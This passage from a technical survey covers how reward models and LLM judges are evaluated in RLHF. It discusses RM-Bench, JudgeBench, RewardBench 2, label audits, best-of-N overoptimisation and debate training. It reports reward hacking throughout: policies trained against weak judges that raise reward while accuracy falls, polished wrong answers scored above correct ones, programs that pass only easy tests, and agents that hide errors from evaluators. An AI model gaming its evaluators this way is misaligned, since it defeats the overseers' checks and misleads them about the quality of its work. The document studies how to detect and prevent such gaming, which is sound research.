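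Whether an agent benefits from hiding errors depends on what evaluators assume about a log that shows none. Sceptical evaluators remove some of the incentive, but they can also lead a successful agent to turn on detailed logging just to prove that it succeeded. The evaluator would have preferred a successful run without the extra output. The paper calls this overjustification, since the agent accepts a worse result to avoid being underrated. Telling annotators to be more suspicious could similarly teach a policy to add unnecessary citations and explanations.

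A judge can also have all the relevant text and still be unable to assess it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems, using the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge read the whole problem and solution, then decided whether the final answer was right. It gave eight verdicts on each solution, and the reward was the share that called the answer right. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only for measurement.

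Training with the judge at first raised accuracy, to a peak of 72.6%. With further training, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, and the judge's verdicts agreed less and less with the truth. This happened sooner with an even weaker judge. The judge could see the information throughout, so reward hacking doesn't require a missing passage or a bug like the one in the reading experiment. But the judge was a language model, so this doesn't show that people would have believed the same solutions.

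Kenton and colleagues also trained the policy to act as a critic, arguing against its own solutions, and let the judge read the criticism before deciding. Accuracy then reached 74.7% and stayed near that level for much longer. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap without access to those answers.

In early trials without a word limit, the criticisms grew much longer and the critic won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long arguments. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, but meant the critic left out details that might have helped the judge.

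## Held-out comparisons that set correctness against style

Kenton and colleagues could tell when accuracy started to fall because they had kept the correct answers for measurement. Developers usually have only a held-out split of their preference data, which contains the same kinds of annotator errors as the training pairs and omits the same cases.

Suppose the split has 1,000 correctly labelled pairs. In 900 of them the correct answer is also the more polished one, and the other 100 are conflict pairs. A reward model that always prefers the more polished answer scores 90%. One that judges correctness but errs on 11% of each kind of pair scores 89%, yet it ranks 89 of the conflict pairs correctly, while the first model gets them all wrong.

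Labelling errors make the split even more misleading. If annotators chose the polished wrong answer in 60 of the 100 conflict pairs, the model that follows polish agrees with 96% of the labels, while a reward model that always prefers the correct answer agrees with only 94%.

### Damage that ordinary accuracy misses

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether annotators would notice if their choices were reversed. Fifty crowdworkers each compared 20 pairs of answers from Anthropic's published preference data. After some choices, they saw the selected answer on a new page and were asked to explain why they had chosen it. Four times per person, the page showed the rejected answer instead, labeled in the heading as their choice.

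The participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four of theirs. One participant was given two explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning star and picked the one about the planet Venus. The next page swapped in the other explanation, that Lucifer is itself a planet, and the participant praised it for being specific and accurate.

Three details make the result less alarming. The page showed only one answer, so participants couldn't compare it with the alternative. In about a third of the swaps, they gave reasons that fitted the answer they had originally chosen, which suggests that they remembered it and didn't read the page closely. The swap also came after the choice, so the result doesn't show that the original choice was wrong.

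It shows that asking annotators to explain their labels is a poor way to catch recording errors. Wu mentions one such error, a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. People found the bug only by inspecting the data months after release, and correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples.

The participants also agreed with Anthropic's existing labels on 56.1% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A held-out split with labels like these is a weak standard even without a recording error.

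In a separate experiment, Wu randomly flipped some of the training labels in Anthropic's data, trained reward models on the altered data and tested them on the original test labels. A small reward model's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the labels flipped and by 4.5 points with 30% flipped. But the average gap between its scores for chosen and rejected answers fell by half with only about 16% flipped. For a larger model, the gap fell by half with about 33% flipped.

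Under the Bradley-Terry formula, label errors can shrink the score gap between two answers without changing accuracy. If annotators choose the better answer 88% of the time, the gap is 2. Flipping 10% of the labels reduces the win rate to about 80% and the gap to 1.4. Accuracy need not change, because it depends only on which answer scores higher, but a policy gains less reward by choosing the better answer.

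The damaged reward models also relied more on length. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them flipped.

Wu then had each reward model pick the best of up to 64 answers and scored its choices with the undamaged model. The benefit of picking shrank as more labels were flipped and disappeared at 50%. The damaged models' own scores still rose with the number of answers, because adding candidates can't lower the highest score.

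Random label flips are easier to detect than a bias toward polish. Wu's test labels had none, so accuracy fell at least a little. Annotators who favour polish would make the same mistakes in the training and test pairs, so accuracy might not fall at all.

### How RM-Bench varies style

A better test needs pairs in which the correct answer is known and the style is deliberately varied. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) built *RM-Bench*, a test of this kind for reward models, because earlier tests, including RewardBench, often paired a strong language model's answer with a weak one's. A reward model can pass those earlier tests by recognising the strong model's style.

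RM-Bench has 1,327 prompts. For each of the 529 mathematics and 228 programming prompts, the researchers sampled several answers from GPT-4o and selected one correct and one incorrect. They checked the mathematics answers against known solutions and ran the programs on tests, so these labels don't depend on anyone's preferences.

The 129 chat prompts ask about facts. GPT-4o wrote a correct answer to each, and the researchers then got it to insert factual errors by filling the prompt with examples of that behaviour. People checked that the original was accurate and that the altered version contained an error. The remaining 441 prompts concern safety. The better answer refuses a harmful request, or helps with a harmless one that sounds alarming, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game.

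In one example about Schrödinger's cat, the correct answer is that the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong answer replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". A public reward model scored the correct answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. When the wrong answer also included a remark about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, its score rose to 4.66. With β at 0.1, that 0.18 lead over the correct answer would turn an even split between the two into 86% for the longer wrong answer.

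The researchers prepared every answer in three styles. GPT-4o's usual answers were detailed and used Markdown, a simple notation for headings, lists and bold text. The researchers had GPT-4o remove the formatting to make a plain version and then summarise that to make a concise one. Each prompt therefore has three correct and three wrong answers, which form nine pairs:

| Style of the correct answer | Wrong answer concise | Wrong answer detailed | Wrong answer detailed and formatted |
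|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Detailed and formatted | Easy | Easy | Normal |

The easy, normal and hard scores are each the average accuracy over the three pairs of that type. Hard pairs are conflict pairs in length and formatting. In the earlier example, where an answer gets a points for being correct and b for polish, the correct answer's score minus the incorrect answer's is a + b in easy pairs, a in normal pairs and a − b in hard pairs.

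A reward model that always prefers the more elaborate answer would score 100% on easy pairs, about 50% on normal ones and 0% on hard ones. Its average would be 50%, the same as for random guessing, but the three separate scores would distinguish the two. The distinction matters because the model would be much worse than random guessing for training a policy.

The difference in length between styles varies by subject. In chat, the concise correct answers average 40 tokens and the formatted ones 423. In programming, the averages are 503 and 664. A hard programming pair therefore tests resistance to length much less than a hard chat pair does.

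### From the first scores to 2026

Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models in 2024. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest average accuracy, at 70.1%. It scored 89.0% on easy pairs, 74.7% on normal ones and 46.6% on hard ones, in which the wrong answer was more elaborate than the correct one. On the hard pairs in mathematics and programming, it scored 28.4% and 30.7%, so it usually chose the wrong answer.

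A 95.7% score on safety raised the model's overall average to 70.1%. Across the other three subjects, the model averaged about 62%. Of the 20 reward models with the highest averages, 13 scored below 50% on hard pairs.

A high score on hard pairs doesn't show that a reward model ignores style. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct scored 69.4% on hard pairs, where the polished answer is wrong, but only 57.5% on easy pairs, where it is right. It seems to have favoured the plainer answer. A reward model that ignored style would score about the same on both.

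More recent reward models do better on hard pairs. In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) report that editing a small Skywork-Reward-V2 model raised its score on these pairs from 60.0% to 66.9%. Their method changes the weights in the reward model's last layer to reduce the influence of features such as length and confidence. Across five reward models, it raised the average score on hard pairs from 52.5% to 60.8%.

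The best hard score in 2026 may be considerably higher. The edited model has 1.7 billion parameters, and the same series includes models with up to 8 billion. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) describes the series as state of the art in resisting length and formatting bias on RM-Bench.

In *Beyond Rubrics*, Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a general language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, as the judge. They gave it written guidance on comparing answers, which a language model had developed from 350 RM-Bench cases. On the remaining cases, the judge averaged 87.8% over all nine pairings, compared with 79.5% without the guidance. They don't report a separate hard score, but it must have been at least 63% for the average to reach 87.8%, even if the easy and normal scores were perfect.

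These figures cover only length and formatting. RM-Bench doesn't vary hedges, citations or agreement with the user, so a reward model that does well on its hard comparisons could still score a confident wrong answer above a hedged correct one.

### JudgeBench and RewardBench 2

JudgeBench also compares correct answers with incorrect ones, but doesn't rewrite them in different styles. According to Yue and colleagues, it has 620 pairs, 350 with answers from GPT-4o and 270 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The pairs cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. The labels come from known answers or running code, and a language model checked the automatic verdicts.

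This makes JudgeBench a good test of whether a judge can recognise a correct answer to a difficult question. It is less useful for explaining failures. A reward model may choose a wrong proof because it looks better or because the model can't follow either proof. *AdaJudge* (Miao, Liang and Du, 2026) reports 66.0% on JudgeBench for its best reward models, but that score alone doesn't show which of these caused the errors.

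RewardBench 2 offers four answers to each prompt, only one of them good, so guessing scores 25% instead of the 50% expected with two answers. If a reward model scored the good answer above each bad one 80% of the time, and these results were independent, it would score the good answer above all three only 51% of the time. The actual figure would usually be higher because the good answer has the same score in all three comparisons. Even so, one attractive bad answer is enough to make the model fail the item.

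The benchmark has six subsets: factuality, focus, mathematics, precise instructions, safety and ties, which has a different format. The focus subset uses the off-topic method that Nemotron-Cascade used for training data, in which a model answers a slightly altered prompt.

| Test | Size | Comparison | Basis of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2,984 pairs | A better answer and a worse one | Human preferences, code tests and manual checks, depending on the subset |
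| RM-Bench | 1,327 prompts, nine pairs each | A correct or safe answer and a worse one, each in three styles | Known answers, code tests and human checks |
| JudgeBench | 620 pairs | A correct answer and an incorrect one | Known answers and code tests |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 prompts | One good answer and three bad ones, except for ties | Programs, model judgements, majority votes and manual checks |

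How the answers are labeled matters as much as the format. For the factuality questions in RewardBench 2, two language models judged the accuracy of each answer, and the developers kept the answers on which the models agreed. If both models rate the same confident falsehood as accurate, it gets the wrong label. Labels based on code tests or known solutions don't have this weakness, although a known solution can be wrong.

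### Wrong labels in the tests

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for such mistakes in seven benchmarks, including all four in the table. They compared the choices of 114 language models and reward models on 20,986 items.

Item response theory is a statistical method from educational testing. It estimates how able each test-taker is and how each question behaves. Here the test-takers are models, and the formula gives the probability that a model chooses the answer labelled as correct:

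P(match with the label) = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

The model's ability is θ and the item's difficulty is b. A larger a means the probability changes more sharply with ability. The probability is close to c for very weak models and to d for very strong ones. The a and b here are unrelated to the points for correctness and polish.

Suppose a test item has two answers, and the label wrongly marks "91 is prime" as the correct one. Weak models pick at random, so they match the label half the time. Strong models factor 91 as 7 times 13 and almost never match it. On a correctly labelled item, strong models would match the label more often than weak ones.

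To find items like this, Land and Bikel fitted the formula to each item twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0. The probability of matching the label rises with ability when d is 1 and falls when d is 0. They flagged an item if the falling curve fitted the models' choices better.

The method flagged 874 items, about 5% of those it could analyse. To check the flags, the researchers had GPT-5.4 assess each label using other models' arguments for and against it. It classified 81% of the flagged items as either mislabelled or too subjective to have one right answer, compared with 3% of the unflagged ones. Among the 200 most suspicious items, excluding subjective ones, it classified 95% as mislabelled.

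Some of the labelling errors are obvious. One item asks about business etiquette in Japan, and the answer labelled better says that women are expected to take the lead in meetings. Other errors came from older datasets whose labels the benchmark developers copied without checking.

The flagged shares vary greatly within RM-Bench:

| Subject | Easy pairs flagged | Normal pairs flagged | Hard pairs flagged |
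|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 15% | 13% | 32% |
| Programming | 10% | 12% | 12% |
| Mathematics | 2% | 1% | 3% |
| Safety | 6% | 5% | 5% |

Land and Bikel object to RM-Bench's comparisons between correct answers that were forced to be concise and detailed wrong ones, because shortening an answer can remove so much that the longer one is better overall, despite its error. One chat prompt asks for a sorting algorithm in the programming language Lean 4, with an explanation of the code. The concise "correct" answer describes the algorithm in a sentence and contains no code. A judge who prefers a detailed answer with a small mistake isn't necessarily biased toward length.

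But the audit can't establish that 32% of the hard chat labels are wrong. It flags an item when strong models disagree with the label, and strong models may share a bias toward detailed answers. Hard pairs are designed to expose that bias, so some may be flagged because they do. GPT-5.4 could have the same bias. Removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 models hardly changed the ranking of suspicious items, but this doesn't rule out a bias common to all of them.

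The audit also flagged six questions from GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test whose labels Land and Bikel treated as correct. On these questions, weak models seemed to answer at random, while strong ones chose the same plausible wrong answer. Land and Bikel therefore treat a flag as a reason to review an item rather than to change its label.

Even if every flagged label were wrong and all the others correct, label errors wouldn't explain the low scores on hard pairs. The flagged share averages 13% across the four subjects, so a perfect judge would score about 87% on hard pairs, well above the edited Skywork model's 66.9%.

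Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-8B agreed with 78% of the labels flagged as suspicious on the preference benchmarks, compared with 38% for other reward models. Its training may have included benchmark items, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to public tests. The training data aren't public, so Land and Bikel couldn't check. The BiasReducer result uses a smaller model from the same series, which is a reason to test that model on new prompts before relying on its high score.

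### Votes against the longer answer

RM-Bench's conflict pairs are artificial, since people rarely choose between an essay and a forced summary of a rival essay. The BiasReducer paper therefore also introduces Arena-StyleConflict, a test made from real votes. It uses cases in which the voter rejected the longer, more formatted answer, drawn from a public collection of about 140,000 Arena votes.

The reward models did much worse on these votes than on RM-Bench's hard pairs. Before editing, their accuracy averaged 32.8% and ranged from 20.3% to 50.7%. Editing raised the average by 18 points, to about 51%.

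These votes record which answer a voter preferred, whether or not it was correct. A voter may have rejected a long answer because it was wrong or because a short one was quicker to read. If the short answer wrongly called 91 prime and the voter chose it for its brevity, the test would still count it as the right choice. A higher score therefore means closer agreement with these voters, but not necessarily better judgement of facts.

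Selecting pairs by the outcome of the vote can also make test scores misleading. Suppose 1,000 voters each compare two equally correct answers, and 600 choose the longer one. The test keeps only the 400 votes for the shorter answer. A reward model that learned the majority's preference perfectly would score 0% on them, and one that always chose the shorter answer would score 100%.

The researchers could check for an overcorrection toward brevity by also reporting accuracy on comparisons where voters preferred the longer answer, just as RM-Bench reports easy scores next to hard ones.

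### Building a held-out set

The first step is to check independently which answers are correct. Code tests and known solutions take the least work. For a question about history or medicine, a specialist can check each claim against sources before seeing which answer the annotators preferred. Two specialists should check a sample independently, since either can be wrong.

Builders can then rewrite both answers in several styles, as RM-Bench did. Someone should check that every rewrite keeps the same claims and still does what the prompt asks. This check would exclude the Lean 4 answer without code. Besides length and formatting, builders could vary whether the same correct answer includes a needless citation, a confident opening or a sentence that flatters the user.

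The set should also include some pairs that differ only in style, like those Bharadwaj and colleagues used. The two versions should get similar scores unless people have a good reason to prefer one.

All versions of a prompt must stay on the same side of the split between training and test data. If the training data include one pair about 91 and the test includes another, the reward model can pass by having memorized the answer. Removing identical prompts isn't enough if reworded copies remain. Developers who also train on conflict pairs need separate prompts for the test, preferably including some they have never published. A much lower score on the private prompts than on equally difficult public ones would suggest that the public test had leaked into training.

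Conflict pairs need their own score because an average can hide a lot, as two attempts to improve reward models show. Miao and colleagues changed how a reward model combines information from different parts of an answer. Wang, Donoway and Murfet weighted training pairs according to their expected effect on RM-Bench performance. The table gives RM-Bench accuracy in percentages.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
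|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini, standard design | 79.1 | 60.2 | 34.7 | 58.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, AdaJudge | 92.2 | 66.0 | 21.1 | 59.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B, original data | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B, reweighted data | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 |

The average for Phi-3.5-mini rose by 1.8 points while its hard score fell by 13.6. A developer who saw only the average would have chosen the version more easily misled by style. With two larger models, AdaJudge raised the hard score above the standard design's. For Gemma, the average hardly changed, although the hard score rose by 14.2 points and the easy score fell by 14.0.

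The Gemma result also shows why developers need a test that played no part in the correction. The researchers chose the weights using RM-Bench losses, with the stated aim of improving the hard score. Accuracy fell by 1.4 points on RewardBench 2, which they used for validation. Developers would need a separate test to determine whether any of these scores predicts how a trained policy will behave.

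Finally, the set has to contain enough conflict pairs. For a reward model with accuracy p on n independent pairs, the approximate 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

At 50% accuracy, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points with 100 pairs and about 5 with 400. A developer using the split of 1,000 pairs with 100 conflict pairs could therefore notice that a reward model fails badly on conflict pairs, but couldn't reliably detect an improvement from 50% to 55%.

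Pairs made by restyling the same answers provide less information than the same number of independent pairs. RM-Bench's 129 chat prompts produce 387 hard pairs, which would give a margin of error of 5 points if they were independent. But a reward model that is wrong about one fact may fail all three hard pairs that depend on it. If the three results always matched, the margin would be nearly 9 points, the same as for 129 independent pairs. Adding new prompts would reduce the margin more than adding styles to the existing ones.

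## Testing answers against tasks with known results

A reward model that usually ranks pairs correctly may still choose badly from a hundred answers. Developers can measure this with best-of-N sampling on problems whose solutions they know. The reward model picks one of N answers to each problem, and the developers check that answer against the known solution or, if it is code, by running it.

### Reading the curve

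Researchers usually plot the accuracy of the picks as n grows, along with two other lines. The lower line is the accuracy of picking at random, which stays flat. The upper line is the share of problems with at least one correct answer among the n, which is the score a perfect judge would get. If each answer has a 20% chance of being right, the upper line is at 89% for ten answers and almost 100% for thirty. A reward model can recognise correct answers if its curve stays close to the upper line, and is worse than random picking if its curve drops below the lower one.

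The simplest case is a reward model that only passes or fails each answer, with the developer taking any answer that passes. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) gives a formula for its accuracy. As n grows, this accuracy levels off at

ceiling = p·h / (p·h + (1 − p)·f),

where p is the share of answers that are correct, h is the share of correct answers that the reward model passes, and f is the share of wrong answers that it passes.

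If 20% of answers are correct, and the reward model passes 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, then out of 100 answers it passes 18 correct ones and 8 wrong ones. Its picks therefore can't be right more than 69% of the time, however many answers it scores. On a harder problem, where only 2% of answers are correct, the limit falls to 16%, because most of the answers that pass are wrong even though the model still passes only 10% of wrong answers.

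### Why the curve can fall

When the reward model gives graded scores, accuracy can rise and then fall as more answers are sampled. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, explain this by comparing the highest-scoring correct answer with the highest-scoring wrong one. With few answers, the higher of the two usually comes from the group with the higher average score. As the number of answers grows, extreme scores matter more, which favors the group whose scores vary more.

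Suppose half of all answers are correct, and the scores of correct and wrong answers each follow a bell curve. Correct answers average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers average 0 with a standard deviation of 1.5.

| Answers drawn | Reward model's pick is correct | At least one answer is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 61% | 75% |
| 5 | 65% | 97% |
| 10 | 63% | 99.9% |
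| 100 | 45% | almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 21% | almost 100% |

This reward model scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one 71% of the time, so it would score fairly well on a pairwise benchmark. But when choosing from a thousand answers, it does much worse than picking at random.

Yano and colleagues also estimate where the two groups' highest scores meet. With μ for a group's average, σ for its standard deviation, and c and w for correct and wrong, the number of answers is

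n* = exp((μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²)).

In the example this gives about 7, close to where accuracy peaks. The estimate is rough because it leaves out the share of correct answers.

The researchers tested six real reward models that rank highly on RewardBench 2. The models scored answers to mathematics and programming problems, with 10,000 answers to each problem and 2,878 combinations of problem and language model. Correct answers had the higher average score in 89% of cases. In 71% of cases, correct answers had the higher average but wrong answers' scores varied more, which is the condition for an eventual fall.

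Yet average accuracy over all the problems mostly kept rising. With one Skywork reward model, it rose from 33.5% with 32 answers to 39.5% with 8,192. One reason is that accuracy may fall only after a very large number of answers. Yano and colleagues' average figures put the crossing point in the tens of thousands of answers for this reward model on competition mathematics, but at about 20 for another reward model on school arithmetic. The average also combines problems on which accuracy rises with problems on which it falls. On the problems where the researchers identified reward hacking, the Skywork model's accuracy rose slightly from 15.7% to 16.2% and then fell to 4.9%.

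That last fall is partly due to selection, since the cases were chosen because accuracy declined. The results for the largest values of n also come from a pool of only 10,000 answers. The highest-scoring answer to a problem appears in more than half of the samples of 8,192, so each problem's result depends on a handful of answers. The bell curves may also exaggerate the danger. On school arithmetic, most of the score distributions had their longer tail at the low end, which makes extremely high scores rarer than a bell curve predicts.

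A developer could respond by drawing fewer answers. Yano and colleagues propose fitting two bell curves to the scores as they come in, treating the higher-scoring one as the correct answers, and stopping near the estimated crossing point. With a reward model from the Allen Institute for AI, this raised accuracy at the largest budget from 34.3% to 35.0% and cut computation by 32%. With the Skywork model, it cut computation by 28% and left accuracy about the same. Because the method uses no answer key, it can't detect when the higher-scoring group consists of polished wrong answers. Wrong answers had the higher average in the other 11% of cases.

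In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) studied how to build training pairs by choosing the best of several answers. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, their reward model also gave overlapping scores to correct and incorrect answers. They wanted labels that followed a single reward, so they dropped the pairs on which the reward model and the answer key disagreed. But a developer testing a reward model should keep those pairs because they contain the model's mistakes.

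### How far to optimise

The best-known measurements of this rise and fall are older and come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which studied how much a policy could be optimised before it got worse by human standards. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They labelled 100,000 pairs with this "gold" model, trained smaller reward models on those labels, optimised answers against the smaller models, and scored the results with the gold model.

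The gold score rose at first and then fell, an effect they call overoptimisation. For best-of-N sampling, the curve followed

gold score = d(k₁ − k₂d),

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model, and k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the reward model. The score peaks at d = k₁/(2k₂). The divergence itself is log n − (n − 1)/n, which grows slowly. If k₁ is 1 and k₂ is 0.25, the peak comes at about 150 answers, but the score doesn't drop back to its starting level until n reaches roughly 24 million. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using up to 1,000 answers and then confirmed that it also held for 60,000.

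Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, but the policy had to move much further from its starting point. The researchers therefore warn against using this distance to compare how strongly different methods optimise. In their tests, the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model had much the same effect as stopping early, and it didn't improve the gold score a policy reached at a given distance.

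Larger reward models and more training data both improved the gold score. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, put a formula to the effect of data, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. With M comparisons and a permitted divergence of K, the gain over the starting model is roughly proportional to

√(min(log M, K)).

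Once K exceeds log M, moving the policy further brings no more improvement and risks overoptimisation. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million would raise the limit on improvement by only about 41%.

Even that gain depends on the labels being right apart from random noise. In both studies, an answer counts as good if the gold model scores it highly. If the gold model overrates polished wrong answers, a policy that learns to write them gets a high gold score.

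### Training nine policies to test the tests

A best-of-N curve shows how a reward model chooses among finished answers, but developers mostly use reward models to train policies. The most direct test is to train a policy with each candidate reward model, but this is usually too expensive. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) did this for nine reward models to find out which cheaper tests predict the result. They published the tests as Preference Proxy Evaluations.

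The tests come in two parts. The first has 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena on answers from 20 language models. The second has 2,555 prompts from five benchmarks with automatic checks, covering general knowledge, mathematics, graduate-level science, programming and following instructions. Each prompt comes with 32 answers from the same language model. The researchers removed prompts where every answer was right or every answer was wrong, because choosing one answer over another could not change the score. They also removed most prompts where fewer than 10% of answers were right, because the right answers might be lucky guesses with nonsensical reasoning.

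The reward models were scored on several measures, including how accurate their picks were with 32 answers to choose from, their highest accuracy at any number of answers, and how often they preferred a correct answer to an incorrect one. A baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which evidently goes by length, preferred the correct program in only 31% of pairs, so the longer program was usually the wrong one. Two of the nine reward models also scored below 50% on programming.

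For the training experiment, the researchers drew 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts from Llama 3.1 8B. For each of the nine reward models, they built a set of preference pairs, with the answer it scored highest as the preferred one and another of the 16 as the rejected one. They then trained a copy of the Llama model on each set by direct preference optimisation and entered the nine copies anonymously in Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024. Users cast 12,190 votes on these copies and three unmodified Llama models.

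| Reward model | Correct answer preferred, all five benchmarks | Correct answer preferred, mathematics | Arena score of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 69% | 79% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 62% | 71% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B | 60% | 73% | 1204 |
| OffsetBias-8B | 64% | 68% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 61% | 71% | 1189 |
| None (original Llama model) | – | – | 1178 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 61% | 70% | 1176 |
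| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 56% | 63% | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B | 63% | 70% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 61% | 65% | 1172 |

The best policy scored 38 points above the original model, which means it would win about 55% of votes between the two. Four policies scored slightly below the original, but within the margin of error. The larger InternLM2 reward model was better than the smaller one at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones, but it produced a clearly less popular policy.

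A reward model's accuracy on individual votes was the best single predictor of the outcome. Its ability to reproduce the overall ranking of the 20 language models had almost no predictive value. Mathematics was the most useful of the tests with known answers. Scores in a reward model's weakest categories also predicted the outcome better than its average score did, and Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit any weakness during training. Scores on the original RewardBench were negatively correlated with the outcome, but the researchers had picked the nine reward models partly for their high RewardBench scores, so there was little difference between them for the benchmark to measure.

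Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 for their evaluations. With only nine policies, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. They also tried many combinations of measure and subject, and some would have correlated well by chance.

A more basic limitation is that the outcome was also measured by human votes. These came from the same website as the votes used to predict them, as did most of the training prompts. If voters like long answers, a reward model that also favors them will agree with past votes and train a policy that wins future ones, whether or not the policy's answers are right. When the researchers adjusted the Arena scores for style, the correlations with vote accuracy fell slightly, while those with the known-answer tests stayed the same. This is consistent with polish explaining part of the correlation between vote accuracy and Arena scores. The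 researchers could have tested this more directly by giving the nine policies mathematics and programming problems and counting correct answers.

Their training method also left overoptimisation largely untested. Direct preference optimisation used a fixed set of answers from the original model, so the reward models never scored any new answers that the policies learned to produce.

### Do better benchmark scores mean better policies?

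Later work tested policies trained by reinforcement learning, where the reward model does score new answers. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found that scores on their benchmark correlated closely with best-of-N results. The scores were helpful but less reliable for policies trained with PPO, and the top reward model didn't guarantee the best policy. Results could be much worse when the reward model and the policy came from different model families. A developer therefore can't assume that a ranking of reward models holds for their own policy.

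*R-Align* (2026) describes two reward models with similar scores on three benchmarks, including RewardBench 2 and the voting part of Preference Proxy Evaluations. The reward rose steadily in training with either model. But one policy kept improving on separate tests of general ability, science, code and following instructions, while the other's performance collapsed. The developers needed these tests during training to see the difference, because it did not show in the benchmark scores or the reward curves.

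When training stops can also change which reward model looks better. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compared judges that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. A policy trained with a specially trained judge peaked at a reference rating of 803 but had fallen to 501 by step 460. A policy trained with the off-the-shelf version of the judge was at 542 by then, so a comparison at that step alone would have suggested that training the judge didn't help. Among judges that gave only a verdict, the specially trained one stayed ahead throughout.

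*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) gives one reason why accuracy on pairs is a weak guide. Accuracy counts every mistake equally, but the effect of a mistake depends on the policy. If a reward model overrates an absurd proof that 91 is prime, this hardly matters if the policy almost never writes such a proof. Overrating a wrong answer that the policy often writes can ruin training.

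Some reward model errors help training. Suppose a policy often gives a partly right answer and rarely a fully right one. If the partly right answer earns a moderate reward, training can make it more and more common and then stall. A reward model that wrongly gives that answer a low score pushes the policy away from it. For the same reason, giving a program partial credit for passing some tests can hinder training when the policy seldom writes a fully correct one. Shang and colleagues built versions of ranking accuracy that account for the harm each error does. These usually predicted the trained policy's performance better than standard ranking accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

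*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) uses the term "proxy gap" for the difference between a benchmark score and the resulting policy's performance. It proposes checking a benchmark against both best-of-N sampling and PPO training. This is sensible, but it helps with correctness only if someone also checks the final answers independently.

### Work without a single answer

Most requests have no answer key. For example, two good reports on the causes of a war may each contain forty factual claims but share only half of them. A checker can split such a report into separate claims, look up each one in a source they choose, and mark it as supported, contradicted or not found.

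This matching takes a lot of time. A language model can do it faster, as Gemini did for the citations in Search Arena, though the accuracy of its labels there is uncertain.

Scoring an answer only by the share of its claims that are true also rewards saying little. A report with three true sentences gets 100%, while one with 38 true claims and two false ones gets 95%. Checkers therefore need a rubric, which an expert can provide, listing what a good answer has to include. For a question about a baby's fever, a doctor might require the answer to ask the baby's age, give the temperature at which to seek help, and warn against aspirin. The doctor should write these criteria before seeing which answer people preferred, because that answer's style may otherwise influence them.

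If a language model applies the rubric, somebody has to compare its marks with an expert's. Raw agreement can flatter the model. Suppose the expert marks 80% of criteria as met. A grader that marks everything as met agrees with the expert 80% of the time and never catches an omission. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the grader and the expert each mark 80% of criteria as met, they would agree on 68% of the criteria by chance. Actual agreement of 85% then gives a kappa of 0.53, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Two experts should also mark the same answers independently. If their kappa is no higher, the criteria are probably too vague, and a better grader wouldn't help much.

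### When the check is wrong

Automatic checks also make mistakes. Shang and colleagues note that checks on mathematics usually ignore the intermediate steps and sometimes misread the final answer, so a policy can get full marks despite a bad proof or lose marks because of its notation. For this reason, Malik and colleagues checked every mathematics item in RewardBench 2 by hand. Marking rules can also reward guessing over admitting ignorance, even when the answer key is perfect.

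Tests can't cover every possible input to a program, so a policy can learn to pass only the easy tests, as in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. Adding more tests reduces this problem, but tests can also be too strict. A test may require a particular function name or error message that isn't in the problem description, so a program that meets the whole description can still fail.

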